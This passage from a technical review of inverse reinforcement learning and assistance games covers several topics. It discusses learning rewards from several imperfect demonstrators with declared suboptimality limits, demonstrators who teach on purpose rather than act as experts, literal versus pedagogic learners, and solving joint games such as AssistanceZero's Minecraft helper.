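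A low β can therefore mean that the demonstrator is clumsy or that the learner's rewards leave out a feature. A clumsy demonstrator calls for more data, while a missing feature has to be added. Bobu and colleagues expect the two cases to be harder to tell apart as the set of possible rewards grows, because some reward will usually fit a single demonstration fairly well.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

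A learner does not need to model the pattern of a demonstrator's mistakes if it knows a limit on how much reward those mistakes lose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that watches several demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal, and knows an upper limit on how far each falls short of optimal. Earlier work by Poiani and colleagues showed that suboptimal demonstrators can shrink the feasible reward set, but it assumed that the learner also had an optimal demonstrator.

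They describe each policy by its occupancy d, which is its discounted visit counts multiplied by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1. Rewards are never negative and also sum to 1. Under a reward r, an occupancy falls short of the best one by

$$\text{SubOpt}(r,d) = \max_{\tilde d}\, r\cdot\tilde d - r\cdot d.$$

If demonstrator k has occupancy d_k and a declared limit ε_k, the learner keeps the rewards that respect every limit:

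$$\mathcal{R}(D) = \{r : \text{SubOpt}(r,d_k)\le\varepsilon_k \text{ for every } k\}.$$

This set is the intersection of the demonstrators' feasible reward sets. Like the set for one optimal demonstrator, it is convex, so the learner can still plan for an average reward. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and shrinks it exactly when she performs worse than her declared limit allows under some reward still in it.

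For example, suppose the learner has to open one of three boxes and only box A is worth anything. One demonstrator opens A half the time and B half the time, so her limit is 0.5, and her choices are also consistent with B being the only valuable box. Another demonstrator with the same limit opens A half the time and C half the time. If only B were valuable, she would fall short by 1, which is more than her limit, so the learner can rule that reward out.

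Kim and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity about the reward by the gap, the most that the truly optimal occupancy d* can fall short of optimal under any reward still in the set. In the box example, the second demonstrator reduces the gap from 1 to 2/3. Kim and colleagues give two upper bounds on the gap, both assuming the declared limits don't exclude the true reward.

One bound applies when the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, come close to optimal behaviour:

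$$\text{Gap} \le \min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big(\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big),$$

where the minimum is over all weighted averages of the pairs (d_k, ε_k). Someone who opens A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, with a limit of 0.1, gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the actual gap is 0.11. For the two demonstrators who open A half the time, the bound is 1.5, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

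The other bound needs no near-optimal demonstrator, only a varied enough group. It guarantees a gap of at most δ if the learner can rule out every reward r̃ that makes d* fall short by more than δ. To do this it needs a demonstrator k and some reward r′ under which d* is optimal, such that:

1. Under r′, demonstrator k falls short by at least ε_k − δ, so she is already close to her limit.
2. Under r̃, d* beats her by more than it does under r′.

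Under r̃, the shortfall of d* is then more than δ, and d* leads her by at least ε_k − δ. Her shortfall is therefore more than ε_k, which rules out r̃. If a slightly stronger version of the condition holds, a finite group of demonstrators is enough.

Kim and colleagues also constructed cases in which older methods keep a large error however small the first bound is. In the maximum-entropy case there are two actions, and a good demonstrator nearly always takes the better one. Many bad demonstrators always take the worse one, and their declared limit of 1 allows them to be as bad as possible. Their choices therefore don't narrow the feasible set, but the maximum-entropy method pools everyone's choices. With β = 1 for every demonstrator and a good demonstrator who is right 90% of the time, four bad ones are enough to make the method rate the worse action higher by the largest possible amount.

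Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimate each demonstrator's expertise from the data instead of fixing it. That wouldn't help in this example, because four consistent people and one dissenter look like four experts and one poor performer. The feasible-set method succeeds because someone specifies which demonstrators to trust.

Ranking methods such as T-REX learn a reward from judgements that one demonstration is better than another. In one counterexample, an expert always takes the best action, and two mediocre demonstrators nearly always take the second-best. Each of the three is ranked above a bad demonstrator. The method puts all the reward on the second-best action, because two of the three comparisons favour it. The example leaves out a comparison between the expert and the mediocre demonstrators, which would have favoured the best action.

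The experiments used a 20×20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts to a goal. In one test, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so later demonstrators were better. In the other, each knew only one portal. Each provided 100 runs of 40 steps and had a declared limit of 0.1. The table gives the shortfall of d* under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
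|---|---|---|
| Later demonstrators know more: feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Later demonstrators know more: maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal: feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal: maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on both this measure and the gap in the two bounds, but it would give the learner no guidance on what to do. Kim and colleagues avoid such rewards by choosing, from the feasible set, the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy. The table therefore supports their method, but it doesn't measure how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform.

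A constant reward has no such advantage in the language-model test. The prompts were arithmetic questions that take one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score responses, and measured how often it scored the correct response above one with a single wrong tool name. Their method ranked the correct response higher 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, below the 50% for a constant reward.

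Part of that advantage may come from extra information. Kim and colleagues gave their method a baseline response with "unknown" in place of every tool, which marked the demonstrators' typical mistake as bad. The maximum-entropy method learned only from the demonstrations, where that mistake was more common than any correct call.

The method also depends on the declared limits. If the demonstrator who opens box A 90% of the time had a declared limit of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the learner would permanently rule out the true reward. If her limit were 1, the learner would learn nothing from her. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but they say better ways of choosing them are still needed.

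## What if the demonstrator adapts to the learner?

A demonstrator can also deliberately depart from the learner's model of her to help it learn. Suppose θ is 0.49 in the office-supplies game, so she slightly prefers staples. As an expert she makes two staples, which earn 1.02, and the learner responds with 90 staples, which earn 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1. A learner that assumes she is acting as an expert concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which earns 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the learner's.

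Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some apprenticeship games, when the learner plays its best response to the expert policy, the demonstrator's best response to that learner is a different policy, so she has a reason to stop following the expert policy.

### Solving the office-supplies game

The learner answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips, one of each with 50 of each, and two staples with 90 staples. A demonstrator who knows this chooses between three totals, one for each of her batches:

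$$2\theta + 90\theta = 92\theta, \qquad 1 + 50 = 51, \qquad 2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta) = 92(1-\theta).$$

Making one of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both of the other values, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. An expert makes one of each only when θ = 0.5.

The learner has no reason to change its policy in response. If she makes two paperclips, θ is now uniform between 51/92 and 1, with a mean of 0.78. The learner prefers paperclips to an even split when the mean is above 5/9, so it still makes paperclips. If she makes one of each, the mean is 0.5 and an even split is best. Each policy is a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium.

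With a uniform prior on θ, the average rewards are:

| | Demonstrator's turn | Learner's turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstration | 1.500 | 67.500 | 69.000 |
| Equilibrium | 1.494 | 67.778 | 69.272 |
| Learner knows θ | 1.500 | 67.778 | 69.278 |

Teaching adds only 0.27 in this game, where it could add at most 0.28. The two players can never do better than an expert demonstrator paired with a learner that knows θ, so the gain from teaching is at most the Bayesian regret remaining after an expert demonstration, which is already small here.

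The gain is large if an expert's behaviour reveals little and a more informative action would lose little reward compared with what is at stake later. For example, suppose the demonstrator in the red-and-warm task can visit a place that is both red and warm, one that is only red, or one that is only warm, and the learner must then choose between the last two ten times. An expert always visits the first place, so the learner has to guess, and the average total is 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. A teacher visits the red-only place if θ is above 6/11 and the warm-only place if θ is below 5/11, which raises the average total to 8.27. If the learner knew θ, the average would be 8.5.

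The learner doesn't have to know that the demonstrator is teaching. If it assumes she is a perfect expert, it takes a visit to the red-only place as proof that θ = 1, since otherwise she would be giving up reward. That belief is wrong when θ is 0.8, but the learner still goes to the right place.

### Generating instructive demonstrations

In larger tasks, finding the demonstrator's exact best response means planning over everything the learner might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced this with a simpler rule for rewards that are linear in features. She picks the path τ that maximises

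$$\theta\cdot\phi(\tau) - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2,$$

where φ(τ) is the path's feature totals, φ_θ is the totals the learner would expect on average from someone with parameters θ, and η sets how much she cares about teaching. The rule suits a learner that uses maximum-entropy IRL, which matches feature totals. If her single path has the totals φ_θ, the true θ is a solution.

For example, suppose two spots on a map have weights 1 and 0.8. Staying at the better spot gives totals of (6, 0) and a reward of 6. Visiting both gives (3, 2) and a reward of 4.6, because the demonstrator uses some steps walking between them. If φ_θ is (3.5, 2), its squared distances from these totals are 10.25 and 0.25. Visiting both is then the better demonstration whenever η is above 0.14.

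They tested the rule on a grid where the demonstrator moves for the first half of the time and the robot for the second half. The reward depended on closeness to 3 or 10 known points, whose weights the robot didn't know. For each of 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, they compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one. Instructive demonstrations led to lower regret for the robot, a smaller distance between the inferred and true rewards, and a smaller difference between the path distributions those rewards predict. In one example, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, while the instructive path visited both good areas.

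The demonstrators were simulated and knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running, so the experiment shows how much teaching can help, but not how much human teachers would help. In *EA : Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Drieux, Goldszal and Rabasse ran their own version 50 times on a 10×10 grid. Instructive demonstrations were still generally better, but they called their findings less conclusive than the original ones because the results varied so much, especially for regret.

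Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how reliable the robot assumed the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from any path, while one that assumes perfect behaviour treats many different rewards as leading to the same path, so the demonstrator cannot show it which reward is hers.

### Do people teach when they demonstrate?

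*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who considers what an observer will infer from her actions. She picks a path with probability proportional to P^α, where P is the probability the observer would assign to the true reward after seeing that path. At α = 2, she is four times as likely to pick a path that leaves the observer 80% sure of the true reward as one that leaves the observer 40% sure.

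They then ran two online experiments with 60 people each. Half the participants did a task, and the other half had to show it to a partner and earned a bonus based on how well the partner did. In the first experiment, people moved to one of three goals on a grid. The showing group took the path that ruled out the other goals on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

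In the second experiment, the grid had a goal and orange, purple and cyan tiles, with each colour either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). People doing the task took an efficient route. People showing it wandered over several safe colours and looped back and forth, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing it. The two groups won about the same number of points, since stepping on a safe tile lost nothing. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, recovered the true reward better from the showing group's behaviour.

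The participants thought they were teaching another person. They might teach a machine differently, particularly if they didn't know how it learned.

### Should the learner assume that she is teaching?

If people teach, the learner could interpret their actions as teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if that interpretation is wrong. They call a demonstrator literal if she only pursues the reward, and pedagogic if she chooses actions to inform a learner that takes her literally. A literal learner best responds to a literal demonstrator, and a pedagogic learner to a pedagogic one.

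In one of their examples, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is fine, a literal demonstrator walks on grass or pavement equally often, while a pedagogic one always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is not fine, both keep to the pavement. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the robot sees the demonstrator on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes a literal demonstrator, still assigns a 1/3 probability to grass being fine, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes a pedagogic one, assigns it zero.

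Now let the robot decide whether to cross a lawn, which earns 3 if grass is fine and −1 if it isn't. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot expects 1/3 from crossing and goes ahead, while the pedagogic robot stays off. Either robot crosses if it saw her on the grass. The average rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal demonstrator | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic demonstrator | 1 | 1.5 |

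Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs always come in this order in any game where both players share the payoff. Write U for that payoff, with one letter for the demonstrator and then one for the robot, where P means pedagogic and L means literal:

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}.$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot best responds to the demonstrator it assumes. The middle one holds because, with a literal robot, a pedagogic demonstrator does at least as well as a literal one. She doesn't need to be perfectly rational, as long as her teaching does no worse than literal demonstration.

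So mistaking a literal demonstrator for a teacher is worse than interpreting a teacher literally. But this compares pairs with different demonstrators, and the robot can't choose who demonstrates. In the lawn example, the pedagogic robot is the better choice if the probability that the demonstrator is teaching is above 1/3. The theorem does guarantee that the literal robot earns at least as much with a pedagogic demonstrator as with a literal one. The pedagogic robot can earn less than this guaranteed minimum.

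Evidence from people favours the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan measured how often each robot guessed the right reward, out of eight, from the demonstrations in the coloured-tile experiment. The pedagogic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though not by a statistically significant margin. It did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

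Part of the reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In a simulation with 70% teachers and 30% literal demonstrators, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still did better, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

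Giving the pedagogic robot a better model of people didn't make it infer the reward more accurately. The new model, a mixture that follows each of the original models half the time, predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better at predicting actions from rewards and worse at inferring rewards from actions. In their proof, the worse predictor infers the reward more accurately because its error cancels an error in the prior. The uniform prior treats two rewards as equally common, but one occurs twice as often in the data. With the correct prior, the better predictor would have inferred the reward just as accurately.

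### Solving the joint game

A learner that wants the full benefit of teaching has to solve for both policies together. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, did this for a simulated kitchen where a person and a robot cook one of four recipes, and only the person knows which. She is Boltzmann-rational, but her Q-values take into account what the robot will infer from each action, and the robot interprets her actions on that basis. The table gives the probability that they cook the right meal:

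| Reliability of the person | Expert demonstration and IRL | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The gain is much larger than in the office-supplies game because one wrong guess about the recipe loses everything, and the person can signal what she wants while giving up almost no reward. In a version with two recipes, the person wants soup but the robot's best guess is salad, so she waits for a turn. Someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add spinach, so a robot that expects her to be informative infers that she wants soup, while a robot that uses standard IRL does not. These are best-case figures, since the simulated person follows the equilibrium that the robot assumes.

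Solving such games used to be practical only for very small problems, because the coordinator in the original reduction has so many rules to choose from. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the need to go through them. A plan σ for the learner consists of its next action and a follow-up plan σ(a^H) for each action a^H that she might take. Because she knows θ and the plan, her best action follows directly, and the value of the plan is

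$$V_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s,\theta) + \gamma\,\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,V_{\sigma(a^H)}(s',\theta).$$

In the office-supplies game, the learner has three responses to each of the demonstrator's three batches, which makes 27 plans. For each plan, the maximum picks the demonstrator's best batch at every θ. The plan with the highest average is the learner's plan in the equilibrium above. In the earlier example with ten values of θ, this method avoids the coordinator's 59,049 rules. It also works for a noisy demonstrator if the maximum is replaced by an average over her action probabilities. Malik and colleagues report that the method made exact solvers several orders of magnitude faster, and that the solutions included teaching that no one had programmed in.

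Even with this improvement, planning over beliefs in the joint game takes too long for a robot to do while it is working, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* instead gives efficient algorithms for both players to improve their policies over repeated rounds and approach the best joint policy. The guarantee depends on the person, as well as the assistant, following a prescribed learning rule.

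The largest assistance game solved so far in this line of work again models the person with a fixed policy. In *AssistanceZero*, an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft without knowing which house she wants. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The method trains a neural network to predict both her goal and her next action, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

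Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted their actions poorly and finished houses much faster than people do. Models that imitated recorded play predicted actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning worked best overall. When this combined model simulated the person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

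### The case for keeping the policy fixed

The most obvious reason to treat the demonstrator's policy as fixed is that it takes far less computation. The two players also don't have to agree on what the demonstrator's actions mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an optimal pair of policies is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the demonstrator learns θ, and that programming a person to follow their half of the pair is infeasible. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing blue to ask for red works just as well, provided both players expect it.

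The office-supplies game has a second equilibrium of this kind. She makes one of each to show that she prefers paperclips, and two paperclips to show that she is nearly indifferent. This code earns 69.03 on average, still more than expert demonstration. But if one player uses this code and the other uses the natural one, the total falls to about 60. Expert demonstration doesn't require the players to agree on a code, because her actions depend only on the reward.

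A fixed policy doesn't have to be an expert's, though. The pedagogic robot also best responds to a fixed policy, but the policy belongs to a teacher who expects to be taken literally. In half of the recorded games used for *AssistanceZero*, people built alongside a human assistant, so its model of the person could include any signals they gave their partner. If a learner has data on how people behave when they know someone is learning from them, it can therefore account for some teaching without solving the joint game.

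The strongest argument for assuming an expert is that the demonstrator can adapt to a learner that does so. In the office-supplies game, a learner that always assumes an expert earns the equilibrium total as soon as the demonstrator starts to teach, because its response to each batch is already the right one. Milli and Dragan suggest building on this by making robots easier to teach, even if that means making them simpler. But in the kitchen, a literal robot misses the meaning of a pause that a person would probably understand.
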